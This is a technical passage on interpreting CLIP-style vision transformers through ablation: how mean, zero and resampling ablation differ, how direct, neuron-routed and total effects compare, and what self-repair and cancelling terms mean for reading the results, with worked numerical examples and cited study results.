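To get terms for SigLIP's earlier layers, a program can pass each layer's output separately through the pooling layer, since each final patch token is a sum of these outputs. The pooling attention weights are held at their measured values, and the layer norm is frozen for each token. The resulting terms for layers and heads are much like those of CLIP's vision transformer, but they are not strictly direct effects, because everything an earlier layer writes passes through the pooling attention before reaching the pooled vector. Comparisons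 between the two models should take this into account, because a layer's term in CLIP depends on what the layer writes to the class token, while in SigLIP it depends on what the layer writes to the patch tokens and on the learned query's attention weight for each patch.

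## Testing which terms matter by mean ablation

Gandelsman and colleagues use mean ablation to test which terms matter for classification. They replace a term's value in every image with its average over many images, classify the images again, and measure how far zero-shot accuracy drops. Checking that the terms add up to the embedding can't show this, because the sum includes terms that are nearly the same for every photograph as well as terms that separate cranes from boxers.

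Write $c_j(I)$ for term $j$ of image $I$, as a vector in the joint space, and $\bar c_j$ for its average. Ablating a set $S$ of terms changes the embedding to

$$M_S(I)=M_{\text{image}}(I)-\sum_{j\in S}\big(c_j(I)-\bar c_j\big)$$

Each bracket is a term's deviation from its average, so ablation removes the deviation and keeps the average. All other terms stay as recorded, and the final layer norm stays frozen. A program can therefore compute any number of ablations from stored terms without running the network again. (Altering a layer inside the network and recomputing the later ones is a different test, which measures the total effect.)

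Let $t_y$ be the unit-length text vector of the image's true category and $t_k$ that of another category. The true category's lead over the other is the inner product of the embedding with $t_y-t_k$. Ablation lowers this lead by

$$\Big\langle t_y-t_k,\;\sum_{j\in S}\big(c_j(I)-\bar c_j\big)\Big\rangle$$

and CLIP gets the image wrong once any of its leads becomes negative. A term can therefore affect accuracy only if it varies between images along a direction that separates categories, and by enough to overturn some of the leads.

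### Mean, zero or another image's value

Two other replacements are common. Zero ablation deletes the term, and resampling replaces it with the same term from another image. A small example shows how they differ. Suppose an embedding has only two terms, A and B, and the numbers below are their contributions to the lead of "crane" over "boxer":

| Image | Term A | Term B | Lead of "crane" |
|---|---|---|---|
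| Crane 1 | 3.1 | −1 | 2.1 |
| Crane 2 | 2.9 | −2 | 0.9 |
| Boxer 1 | 3.1 | −4 | −0.9 |
| Boxer 2 | 2.9 | −5 | −2.1 |

The intact model gets all four right. The two terms have averages of equal size, 3 and −3, but only B distinguishes the categories.

| Replacement | Accuracy without A | Accuracy without B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | 50% |
| Zero | 50% | 50% |
| Another image's value, averaged over all swaps | 100% | 33% |

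Zero ablation makes A look as important as B. Without A's constant 3, nothing balances B's average of −3, and every image is classified as a boxer. The classification does depend on A, but A carries no information about the image. The same problem would probably arise in CLIP, because Gandelsman and colleagues, in their later paper on neurons, describe the direct effects of the MLPs as close to constant. Zeroing them would shift every image's scores by roughly the same amounts, and any resulting loss of accuracy would reveal little about what the MLPs detect.

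Resampling handles A correctly but introduces evidence from a different image. When B is resampled, accuracy falls below chance because two of the three possible replacement images belong to the other category.

The size of the disturbance also differs. If $V$ is the average squared length of a term's deviation from its mean, the average squared length of the change to the embedding is

$$\text{mean: } V\qquad\text{resampling: } 2V\qquad\text{zero: } V+\lVert\bar c\rVert^2$$

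Replacing a term with its mean disturbs the embedding no more than any other fixed replacement would, so accuracy losses from different kinds of ablation are not comparable, even for the same term.

When mean ablation replaces a direct effect, the average passes only through the frozen norm and the projection, which are linear. No later layer receives it as input. This means a common objection to mean ablation mostly does not apply to direct effects, namely that the average may be a vector no real image produces and so may give later layers an input unlike anything in training.

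### Which images supply the mean

Gandelsman and colleagues compute the means over the ImageNet validation set, which they also use to measure accuracy. In their later work on neurons, they use about 5,000 images from the training set. Bu and Gandelsman use 1,000 ImageNet images for their ResNet experiments, and Peng and colleagues average over each batch as they process it.

The number of images used to compute the mean hardly matters. Using $K$ images separate from the test set raises the average squared disturbance from $V$ to $V(1+1/K)$, an increase of 0.1% for 1,000 images. Using the test images isn't a serious leak, since the mean uses no labels and each image makes up only 1/50,000 of it.

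The mix of images matters more, especially with batch means. ImageNet is usually stored with one folder per category, so reading the files in order can produce batches of a single category. A late attention layer's mean over such a batch would still encode the category, so ablating the layer would seem harmless. Shuffling the images first prevents this.

On a task with only two categories, the mean also adds the same offset to every image's score. If most of the averaged images show landbirds, replacing an informative term by its mean pushes every image towards "landbird", so part of the change in accuracy comes from a shift in the decision threshold. Averaging over a balanced set of images reduces this problem.

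### One term at a time or many together

Suppose two heads each add 2 to the true category's lead, and everything else subtracts 1, so the lead is 3. Removing one head reduces the lead to 1, and CLIP still gets the image right. Removing both reduces it to −1, and CLIP gets the image wrong. Ablating only one head at a time would suggest that neither matters.

Ablating groups of terms reveals this kind of redundancy, but the Large model's 384 heads have $2^{384}$ possible groups, so researchers have to choose an order. Gandelsman and colleagues ablate the first attention layer, then the first two, and so on towards the end. Balasubramanian and colleagues start from the last layer and work backwards. If ablating from the front preserves accuracy, the late layers are sufficient without the variation in the early ones. The early layers are insufficient on their own if accuracy collapses when researchers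 ablate from the back. Neither result implies the other, because early and late layers might each be sufficient on their own.

Bu and Gandelsman rank all pairs of a neuron and an attention head in ResNet CLIP by the length of their largest contributions. Keeping the top 20% and ablating the rest lowers ImageNet accuracy by about 5%. This shows that a small fixed set of pairs is enough to preserve most of the accuracy, but not that every pair in the set is necessary.

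### What accuracy misses

Accuracy measures only the net change in correct predictions. If ablation lowers it by one percentage point, CLIP may get 1% of the images newly wrong and none newly right, or 5% newly wrong and 4% newly right. Measuring the share of images whose predicted category changes would distinguish the two cases.

The categories also determine which changes the test can detect. With two categories, only the image embedding's component along $t_1-t_2$ affects which category is predicted, and this is one direction in the Large model's 768-dimensional joint space. Ten categories cover at most nine directions. ImageNet's thousand categories could cover the whole space, but they may differ very little along some directions, such as those for the weather or the style of a photograph.

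An alternative is to measure the change in the embedding itself, for example as the average cosine similarity between the intact and ablated versions. This detects changes along any direction, including changes that don't affect the task. Accuracy is more relevant for zero-shot classification, but the change in the embedding is more informative when the embeddings are inputs to an image generator.

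Ablation can also change accuracy for single categories much more than it changes overall accuracy. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* examines how the Large OpenCLIP model classifies 25,416 photographs of people into 42 professions. Ablating four heads raised overall accuracy from 64.30% to 64.72%, but accuracy rose 7.6 points for doctors and fell 5.4 points for nurses. This happened because CLIP had been labelling many female doctors as nurses, and the ablation made it answer "doctor" more often for both professions.

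### Random controls

The audit included a control to check whether ablating any four heads would have had the same effect. It measured bias with Cramér's $V$, which is 0 if the predicted professions of people with the same true profession don't depend on gender, and 1 if the dependence is as strong as possible. The four heads came from a search for heads whose output aligns with descriptions of gender. Two were in layer 21, one in layer 22 and one in layer 23 (counting from 0). For the control, the researchers ablated random heads from the same layers, in the same numbers, and repeated this ten times with a new draw each time. They ran the same kind of control for three heads linked to age.

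| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Cramér's $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| None (gender) | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Four suspected gender heads | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Four random heads | 64.16% ± 0.27 | 0.381 ± 0.002 |
| None (age) | 64.30% | 0.224 |
| Three suspected age heads | 64.50% | 0.222 |
| Three random heads | 63.87% ± 0.45 | 0.226 ± 0.001 |

Matching by layer is essential because five-sixths of the 384 heads are in the first 20 layers, where ablation has almost no effect. Nearly any late head would look important compared with heads drawn at random from all layers.

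The audit partly acknowledges a weakness in this control. The researchers tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds for suspecting a head and kept the one with the lowest $V$ that did not reduce accuracy, but they did no such search for the random sets. If $V$ for random sets were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.002, the lowest of 2,400 independent sets would typically be about 0.007 below average. The suspected gender heads are 0.019 below the random average, so the search alone is unlikely to explain their result. The suspected age heads are only 0.004 below it, a difference that a search could easily produce.

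The bell curve is a doubtful assumption, though, because one head seems to cause most of the drop. Among doctors, ablating L23.H4 alone lowers $V$ from 0.399 to 0.237, and ablating all four heads lowers it to 0.212. Each random set had a 1 in 16 chance of including L23.H4, so there is about an even chance that none of the ten did, and the true spread may be wider than 0.002. Still, the control supports the claim that a typical group of late heads doesn't have this effect.

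The doctor results also show that ablation effects need not be additive. Ablating the four heads one at a time changes $V$ by −0.162, −0.044, −0.043 and +0.003, which sum to −0.246. Ablating them together changes it by only −0.187.

### MLPs and attention layers on ImageNet

Gandelsman and colleagues tested three OpenCLIP models, the Base model with 16-pixel patches (B/16) and the Large and Huge models with 14-pixel patches (L/14 and H/14). They ablated all the MLP terms together. In a separate test, they ablated the class token's contribution from attending to itself.

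| Model | Intact | Without MLP terms | Without the class token's attention term | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

The paper calls the effect of the MLPs negligible. That is fair for L/14, which loses 1.13 percentage points of accuracy when they are mean-ablated, but less so for B/16, which loses 3.18 points and so makes 11% more errors. Mean-ablating the class token's own attention term lowers each model's accuracy by about one point.

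In every row, the loss from ablating both is smaller than the sum of the separate losses. This is probably partly because the correct category leads by so little on some images that either ablation alone makes CLIP misclassify them, and each of these images counts only once in the combined loss. For B/16, accuracy is even slightly higher after ablating both than after ablating the MLPs alone, by 0.28 points or 140 images. This can happen because a term's deviation can point towards the wrong category, in which case removing it helps.

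They ablated the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first. Accuracy barely changed until only the last four layers were left, then fell sharply when they ablated those too. In L/14, the contributions of the first 20 of 24 attention layers can therefore be replaced by their averages with little loss of accuracy.

The earlier test with 60 sentences per head combined these ablations by holding everything except L/14's last four attention layers at its average. Its accuracy was 72.77%, only 1.35 points below the result for ablating the MLPs alone. These four layers, which contain one sixth of the model's heads, therefore supply almost all the image-specific variation in the final sum that matters for ImageNet accuracy.

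### How to read a small drop

A small drop shows that a term's variation between images isn't needed for this task, as long as the other terms are intact. The term can still be large, like term A in the example, because mean ablation doesn't change a constant.

A term's variation may be unnecessary because the term hardly varies, because it varies along directions that don't separate the categories, or because other terms carry the same useful information. A user can't distinguish these cases by accuracy alone. To check whether the MLP terms are nearly constant, a user could add them up for each image and compare the variance of this sum with the variance of the whole embedding.

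A small drop also doesn't mean the network would still work without the layer, because later layers use its output. According to the demographic audit, its own method would miss an early head that passes on information about gender, because the early layers' direct effects are already close to their averages.

Peng and colleagues' ablations don't fully support their conclusion that the MLPs mainly normalize and rescale features and add no new semantic content. The ablations change only what the MLPs write to the class token, and leave in place the MLPs' effects on the patch tokens that attention heads later read.

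### A replication with a puzzling column

Peng and colleagues ran similar ablations on four OpenCLIP models, including B/32, a Base model with 32-pixel patches. They also ablated all the attention terms at once:

| Model | Intact | Without MLP terms | Without "class token" | Without both | Without attention terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 65.63 | 64.52 | 64.96 | 64.27 | 0.18 |
| B/16 | 68.58 | 67.73 | 68.16 | 67.09 | 0.13 |
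| L/14 | 74.01 | 73.22 | 73.72 | 73.15 | 0.05 |
| H/14 | 76.40 | 75.36 | 75.88 | 75.28 | 0.03 |

Mean-ablating the MLP terms lowers accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points, which supports the earlier finding that their direct effects matter little. Mean-ablating the attention terms lowers accuracy to about 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. The batches must therefore have contained a mix of categories, since single-category batches would have preserved much of the accuracy.

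The MLP terms could still contain information about the category despite the results in the last column. Suppose the average embedding scores 0.5 higher for "crane" than for "boxer", and the MLP terms raise this lead by 0.1 for every image of a crane and lower it by 0.1 for every image of a boxer. CLIP would label every image "crane", although the MLP terms separate the two categories perfectly. One could test for this by subtracting each category's average score over all images before picking the category with the highest score.

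For B/16, ablating the MLPs lowers accuracy by 0.85 points in one group's test and 3.18 in the other's. One possible cause is how each group assigns the constant from the final layer norm. Gandelsman and colleagues assign all of it to the attention terms, including the correction for the mean of the MLPs' output. If the MLPs add the same amount to every entry, and this amount varies between images, ablating the MLP terms removes that variation but leaves the correction for it, which introduces an error unrelated to the MLPs' information. Peng and colleagues assign about half of the constant to the MLPs, so ablation also removes part of the correction. It is uncertain whether this explains the gap, because the two groups' accuracies for the intact model also differ. Repeating the test with each term centred on its own mean would remove the problem.

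The "class token" column shows losses of 0.29 to 0.67 points, which are harder to explain. Peng and colleagues say that this column shows the ablation of the initial class token, which they describe as a global visual prior. But that token is the same for every image, so replacing it with its average should change nothing.

The treatment of the final layer norm could account for some of this. With $n=2L+1$ equal shares of the constant, the initial class token's term is

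$$\frac1s\,P\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,e+\frac1n\Big(P\beta-\frac{\mu}{s}\,P\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\mathbf 1\Big)$$

and $\mu$ and $s$ vary between images even though $e$ doesn't. Averaging this term therefore removes a little variation that comes from the rest of the network. If, for example, the term is a tenth as long as the embedding and $1/s$ typically varies by 5%, the scale alone shifts the embedding by about 0.5% of its length. That could overturn the closest decisions, but it seems a small cause for a loss of up to 0.67 points.

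A simpler explanation is that the column shows the class token's own attention term. Gandelsman and colleagues label that term "class token" in a similar table, and they found losses of about one point. This is a guess, but anyone with the code could check it by inspecting the vectors the program averages. Vectors from the initial class token must all lie in a single plane, because only two numbers in the formula above vary, while vectors from the attention term would spread over many more dimensions.

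A user can avoid the problem by averaging each component's output to the residual stream before applying the image's own $P_I$, and by keeping the constant separate. Ablating the initial class token then has exactly zero effect, as it should.

### Other models

The concentration in late layers also appears in OpenAI's original B/32 model, which has 12 layers and a different training set from OpenCLIP's. Gandelsman and colleagues repeated the cumulative ablation on this model in the appendix of their paper on neurons. The attention layers with the largest direct effects were layers 9 to 11, the last three when counting from 0.

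Balasubramanian and colleagues ablated the attention layers and MLPs of six vision transformers, working backwards from the last layer. In the B/16 version of CLIP, removing the last few layers reduced ImageNet accuracy to zero. Together with the ablations that started from the first layer, this shows that the late layers' direct effects are necessary for CLIP's ImageNet classification and sufficient for all but a few points of its accuracy.

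DINOv2 behaved like CLIP. In four models trained on ImageNet (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT), accuracy fell more gradually and reached zero only after more than half of the layers were ablated. Ablating the last four layers of MaxViT, which combines attention with convolutions, reduced its accuracy very little. In all six models, the first few layers contributed little.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models trained on ImageNet store features useful for its categories redundantly in many layers. DINO and DINOv2 both learn without labels, but only DINO was trained on ImageNet, so comparing them supports the idea that the training data matters. But the six models also differ in design and training method, so this evidence is only suggestive. A stricter test for CLIP would be to train the same architecture with the same loss on different images and repeat the ablation.

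### Tasks other than ImageNet

On some tasks, ablation improves accuracy. On Waterbirds, where CLIP has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, the background is misleading for some images. Gandelsman and colleagues used the text descriptions of the heads to pick out those that respond to locations, and ablated them. Peng and colleagues later ran the same method for comparison. The numbers are accuracies on the worst combination of bird and background:

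| Model | Intact | Random heads | Location heads | Intact (Peng and colleagues) | Location heads (Peng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | – | – | – | 34.6 | 38.6 |
| B/16 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 50.9 | 64.2 |
| L/14 | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| H/14 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 41.3 | 48.9 |

The control is the best result from five attempts at ablating ten random heads, which makes the comparison stricter. Ablating random heads improved L/14's worst-group accuracy by 10 points, probably because this metric, on a two-category task, is sensitive to anything that shifts the balance between the categories. Ablating the location heads improved it by 25.2 points, so only about 15 of those points clearly depend on the choice of heads.

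Peng and colleagues also tested the same method on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars pasted onto urban or rural backgrounds next to a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. There it lowered B/16's average accuracy from 63.1% to 53.9%. Accuracy rose from 37.2% to 50.8% on images with a misleading background, but fell from 70.0% to 52.8% when the second object was misleading, and from 82.0% to 58.0% when the background and the second object both matched the car.

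The effect can also depend on the model. On COCO-GB, a set of photographs with equal numbers of men and women, the method narrowed the accuracy gap between the sexes from 6.2 to 2.4 points for B/16 and widened it from 6.0 to 8.8 points for B/32.

These tests concern selected heads, whereas the results above for MLPs and whole attention layers come from ImageNet. Anyone discarding the MLP terms or the early attention layers for a different task should first repeat the ablation on images from that task. For the MLPs, this requires storing only each image's embedding and the sum of its MLP terms, about 6 KB per image in the Large model.

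## What the direct effects leave out

Replacing the MLP terms with their averages lowers CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by only one to three points. This doesn't show that the MLPs do little, because those terms cover only what the MLPs write to the class token. In the Large model, each MLP writes to 257 tokens, and the network discards the 256 patch tokens at the end. Anything an MLP or attention layer writes to a patch token therefore has a direct effect of zero by construction, even if every later head depends on it.

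In the last block, writes to patch tokens have no effect, because no later layer reads them. Writes to patch tokens in the other 23 blocks can reach the class token through a later attention head, and the layer sum then includes them in that head's contribution.

### From an MLP neuron to the embedding

Each number that comes out of an MLP's nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron. The neuron's write vector is the column of the MLP's second matrix that this number multiplies. Let $p_i^{l,n}$ be the activation of neuron $n$ of block $l$ at token $i$, and $w^{l,n}$ its write vector. The neuron's output can then reach the embedding in four steps:

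1. The MLP adds $p_i^{l,n}w^{l,n}$ to the residual stream of patch $i$.
2. The residual stream carries this vector to a later block $l'$. The layer norm at the entrance to the attention layer rescales it. With the norm's mean and standard deviation held at their measured values, this step is a multiplication by a matrix $D_i^{l'}$.
3. Head $h$ multiplies the result by its value-output matrix and by the class token's attention weight for patch $i$, and adds it to the class token's residual stream.
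4. The projection $P_I$, which includes the frozen final layer norm, carries it into the joint space.

Multiplying these factors gives the contribution of one path. Adding up the paths through all later heads and all tokens gives

$$\phi_n^l=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\alpha_i^{l',h}\,p_i^{l,n}\;P_I\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,D_i^{l'}\,w^{l,n}$$

Gandelsman and colleagues introduced the second-order effect in their 2024 study of CLIP's neurons. It is the part of a neuron's influence that passes through exactly one later attention head.

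The layer sum already includes routed effects, so adding them to the head contributions would count the same content twice. Each token that a head takes as input is the sum of its starting value and everything that earlier layers added to it, so one can split the head's contribution further by the layer that added the content.

In the earlier example with two heads and two patches, head 1 gave patch 1 an attention weight of 0.7. The content it read there had a score of 2 for the text, so the contribution was 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Suppose that 1.5 of that 2 came from a single MLP neuron in an earlier block. The neuron's effect through head 1 is then 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, but the decomposition assigns this 1.05 to head 1 and patch 1 instead of the neuron.

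### Why a head attends where it does

The formula for the routed effect, like the layer sum, takes the attention weights as given. It uses the class token's attention weight of 0.7 on patch 1 but leaves out how that weight was computed. The weight depends on how well the patch's key matches the class token's query, and earlier layers affect both.

Suppose the same neuron also made patch 1's key match the query better, so that without it patch 1's exponential in the softmax would be one seventh as large. The attention weights for the class token, patch 1 and patch 2 would change from 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Patch 1's content would score 0.5 and patch 2's would still score −2, so head 1's contribution would fall from 1.2 to −0.375. The routed effect accounts for 1.05 of this 1.575 drop. The other 0.525 comes from the change in attention, which neither the layer sum nor the routed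 effect includes.

CLIP's high-norm tokens are an example of an effect that the decomposition leaves out. A few MLP neurons produce these tokens and draw the class token's attention to their positions. The neurons do this by writing to patch tokens, so the sum over layers has no term for it, even though accuracy fell when Jiang and colleagues switched the neurons off.

A formula from Edin and colleagues gives the size of such effects. Let $g_k$ be the score of what a head reads from token $k$. Raising token $j$'s attention score, the number that goes into the softmax, changes the head's contribution at the rate

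$$\alpha_j\Big(g_j-\sum_k\alpha_k g_k\Big)$$

The bracketed term is the difference between token $j$'s score and the head's current average. For patch 1 in the intact example, the rate is 0.7 × (2 − 1.2) = 0.56. If the tokens that receive nearly all the attention have the same content, the rate is close to zero for each of them, because any attention one loses goes to another with the same content.

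Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. In their example, a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens with a value of 1 and ignores a third token with a value of 0. Removing one of the first two tokens leaves the output at 1, but removing both changes it. They tested this in language models, but it probably happens in CLIP too, since photographs often have many neighbouring patches that look alike. An earlier layer that directs attention to a uniform blue sky could seem unimportant in any test that disturbs one patch at a time.

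### The neurons just before the late heads

Gandelsman and colleagues measured routed effects mainly in OpenAI's 12-layer B/32 model. For one MLP at a time, they mean-ablated the routed effects of all its neurons and reclassified the ImageNet validation set. Accuracy fell most for the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 (counting from 0), which come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects, 9 to 11. The MLP in layer 11 can't have a routed effect, because no attention layer follows it.

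For layer 9, accuracy dropped to 29.6%. The intact model gets about 63% (Radford and colleagues reported 63.2%, though the exact value depends on the text templates). One MLP's routed effects therefore account for more than 30 points. In OpenCLIP's version of B/32, ablating the direct effects of all 12 MLPs together lowered accuracy by about one point. The models' different training data is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The result is also evidence against Peng and colleagues' view that the MLPs add no new semantic content.

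In the Large OpenCLIP model, the largest drop was smaller and the effects were spread over more layers. A deeper network has more MLPs that could contribute to the same computation, so ablating one at a time may underestimate their combined effect.

Each neuron matters for few images. Replacing the routed effect of every neuron in the layer with its average made little difference to accuracy, as long as the roughly 2% of images with the strongest effects for each neuron kept their own values. Replacing the effects only for each neuron's 100 most strongly affected images caused a significant drop.

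A neuron's routed effect also points in roughly the same direction whenever it is large, so Gandelsman and colleagues could describe that direction with text. One neuron in layer 9 matched descriptions of snow and frost. Another matched limousines, yachts and pinstriped suits, which look little alike. They used such overlaps to make misleading pictures. For a pair of categories such as "dog" and "deer", they looked for words that the relevant neurons associated with the wrong category, then had an image generator draw the right object together with the things those words named.

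On average, CLIP classified 22.7 of 100 dog pictures made this way as deer. The average was 6.3 when the directions came from the neurons' total effects, and 0.3 when the neurons were chosen at random. For four other pairs, the routed effects gave between 5 and 8 successes in 100. These rates are low, but they were higher than the alternatives' on every pair, which suggests that the routed directions capture something about how CLIP scores new images.

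Bu and Gandelsman later criticized the measure for adding up paths that go through different heads and may carry different concepts. In their ResNet model, one neuron responded to butterflies in general, but its path through one head responded mostly to butterflies on clothing.

### Do later layers compensate?

Gandelsman and colleagues also ablated the layer 9 neurons inside the network. They replaced each neuron's activation at each token with its average for that token position, then recomputed everything after it. They call the resulting change the indirect effect, but it is the total effect in the terms used here because it includes every path to the output. Accuracy fell by about 11 points, to 52.3%, rather than by 34.

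They attribute the difference to self-repair. On this reading, the later layers change their outputs in response to the missing information and make up for much of the loss. When only the routed effects are averaged, the later layers' other outputs stay as recorded, so they cannot compensate.

The recomputed later layers do seem to offset part of the damage, but that can happen in more than one way. Suppose the layer 9 neurons add 3 to the lead of the right category through later heads, and one later layer depends on them. It could be a backup that adds nothing normally and 2 when the 3 is missing. Or it could be an opponent that normally subtracts 2 and stops when there is nothing left to oppose:

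| Later layer | Intact lead | Routed effect removed | Neurons ablated, later layers recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup (everything else adds −1) | 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Opponent (everything else adds 1) | 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 | 0 − 2 + 1 = −1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

The leads are the same in both rows, so accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish a backup from an opponent. In both cases the later layer adds 2 more when the contribution of 3 is removed, and the two cases differ only by a constant.

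Work on language models has found both patterns. McGrath and colleagues found that after an ablation, later attention layers contributed more, while later MLPs that had been counteracting the ablated layer did so less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced part of the effect to neurons in the last MLP that counteract an earlier head, but concluded that other mechanisms were also involved.

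Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that one mechanism explains self-repair and is already active in the intact model. They studied four language models that judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry about half of the verdict. They weakened the signal of these neurons in steps, reversed it, and measured how the contributions of later components changed. The contributions mostly changed along a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on only when the signal becomes weak enough should stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later directions (mostly single neurons), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those moved against the signal.

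Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the response at two others fairly well. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words for true and false, so the proportion of opponents may differ elsewhere in the models. The task is also narrow, and CLIP may not behave the same way.

The same approach would work on CLIP. One could scale down the layer 9 neurons' deviations from their averages in steps and record every later layer's direct effect at each step. This would show which layers respond and whether their response begins suddenly. Gandelsman and colleagues report only the overall accuracy.

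The 29.6% and 52.3% figures are also hard to compare because the two ablations average different things. The routed effect depends on both the activation and the attention weight, so replacing it with its average removes variation in both. The ablation inside the network fixes only the activation. For example, if a neuron's activation is always 3 at the class token and 1 at every patch, it carries no information about the image. But if a head gives the class token a weight of 0.2 in one image and 0.6 in another, the attention-weighted average of the activations is 1.4 in the first and 2.2 in the second. Averaging the routed effect removes this difference, even though it comes from the head's attention. Some of the drop to 29.6% may therefore come from removing variation in attention rather than information from layer 9. A fairer comparison would keep the recorded attention weights and average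 only the activations in the formula for $\phi_n^l$.

Rescaling by the layer norms can also contribute, but it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues examined in language models.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) studied a vision model that combines attention with another type of layer, and tested whether later layers react in the same way to any disturbance of a given size. The control replaced a block's output with an equally large disturbance unrelated to what the block had computed. Compensation depended on the content of the removed block, not on size alone. The same control on CLIP's layer 9 would test whether this is also true there.

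### Ablating heads inside the forward pass

A head's total effect can also differ greatly from its direct effect. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, ablated each of the 144 heads in the Base version of Chinese-CLIP, a model trained on about 200 million Chinese image-text pairs. They tested it on retrieval, where the model must find the image that matches a caption among 1,000 images. Their measure, mean recall, averages how often the right image ranks first, in the top five and in the top ten. The intact model scored 79.9%.

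Counting layers and heads from 0, these were the largest changes in either direction:

| Largest gains | Change in mean recall | Largest losses | Change in mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| L11.H6 | +1.2 | L11.H1 | −3.7 |
| L10.H7 | +0.9 | L8.H2 | −3.3 |
| L10.H9 | +0.9 | L3.H11 | −2.7 |
| L9.H9 | +0.8 | L11.H9 | −2.6 |
| L11.H0 | +0.8 | L11.H3 | −2.0 |

The five largest gains all come from layers 9 to 11, where the direct effects were largest in OpenAI's B/32 model. Of the eleven heads with losses of more than one point each, seven are in the last layer, but the other four are in layers 2, 3, 5 and 8. If Chinese-CLIP's direct effects are as concentrated as those of the other CLIP models, nearly all the loss from a head like L3.H11 must pass through later layers, and mean ablation of its direct effect would not have shown it.

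The largest gain is probably partly luck, because it is the best of 144 results on one set of images. To check, Lin and colleagues ablated all the heads whose removal had helped individually and tested the model on new images. Mean recall rose by 2.6 points on the original images and by 1.5 on the new ones, so a large part of the improvement was real.

Their ablation also differs from mean ablation. They multiply a head's attention weights for all patches by 0.1 and rescale the weights to sum to one, for every token that receives the head's output. If the class token's weight was 0.2 and the patches' weights totaled 0.8, the class token's weight becomes 0.71. In an early layer, where the class token contains little about the image, the head then writes something close to a constant. In a late layer, the class token already contains a summary of the image, and the head writes more of that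 summary. Some gains in the late layers might come from this increase. Repeating the test with each head's output replaced by its average would show whether they do.

Lin and colleagues also searched for good sets of heads to ablate using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. The sets it found typically contained 30 to 40% of all heads. Ablating the heads selected by a version of the search adapted to ImageNet raised the Large OpenCLIP model's zero-shot accuracy from 72.62% to 74.11%.

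In the OpenCLIP models, the search removed more heads from the early and late layers than from the middle. This suggests that removing heads from the middle layers often does harm, even though the direct effects of those layers are nearly irrelevant to ImageNet accuracy. If removing a head made no difference, whether the search removed it should be a matter of chance, and the middle layers would not be expected to have a lower count.

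### Terms that cancel

Even a large term in the sum may have little influence on the embedding. A later component may read what an earlier one wrote and write the opposite, so that the two terms nearly cancel. This could help the network by freeing part of the residual stream for other content.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of later heads removing an earlier head's output in a four-layer language model. To track the earlier head's output $b$, they computed $a\cdot b/\lVert b\rVert^2$, where $a$ is the residual stream at a later point. This ratio is 1 while the output is fully present and 0 once it is gone. For one head in the first layer, it stayed near 1 until the third layer and then dropped close to 0. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed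 about 91% of that head's output in the median case.

When Janiak and colleagues removed the first head's output from the content those six heads read, the ratio stayed at 0.91 instead of dropping to 0.12. The later heads were therefore responding to the first one.

The early head's direct effect on the model's predictions did not depend on the input sentence. The head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top" as the next word in a sentence about a cupboard, but its contribution was the same when it was given unrelated text. Mean ablation avoids this mistake because replacing a constant contribution with its mean changes nothing. Cancellation between terms that vary from image to image is harder to deal with, because ablating either term alone leaves the other uncancelled, which makes both look essential.

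The cumulative ablation by Gandelsman and colleagues indirectly suggests that large cancellations between early and late attention terms are unlikely in CLIP, at least along directions that separate ImageNet categories. Suppose an attention layer in the middle of the Large model added 3 to the right category's lead and one of the last four layers subtracted 2.7. Ablating all layers up to the middle one would remove the 3 and leave the −2.7, so accuracy should fall sharply. Instead, accuracy barely changed until only the last four attention layers were left. This argument doesn't cover cancellation among the last four layers or in patch tokens, where one layer could erase another's output before any head reads it.

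Anyone who has stored the terms can check whether two heads in the last layers cancel by computing how much each adds to the difference between two categories' scores, over many images. If the contributions are similar in size and have a strong negative correlation, the two heads mostly cancel. The correlation doesn't show that one head responds to the other. Showing that requires an intervention like that of Janiak and colleagues.

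### Choosing between direct, routed and total effects

The right measure depends on the question:

| Question | Effect | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Which heads and patches make up this image's score for "crane"? | Direct | Read the terms of the sum from one run |
| What does an MLP neuron contribute through later heads? | Routed | Record its activation at every token and the later attention weights in one run |
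| Why does a head attend to this patch? | Total effect on the attention weight | Change an earlier component, rerun the network up to that head, and compare the weights |
| Would CLIP still work without this head or layer? | Total | Ablate it inside the network and recompute all later layers |
| Does CLIP's answer depend on this part of the picture? | Total | Cover that part of the image and run the network again |
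| Do later layers compensate for an ablation? | Total, and the direct effects of later layers | Compare the later layers' terms before and after the ablation |

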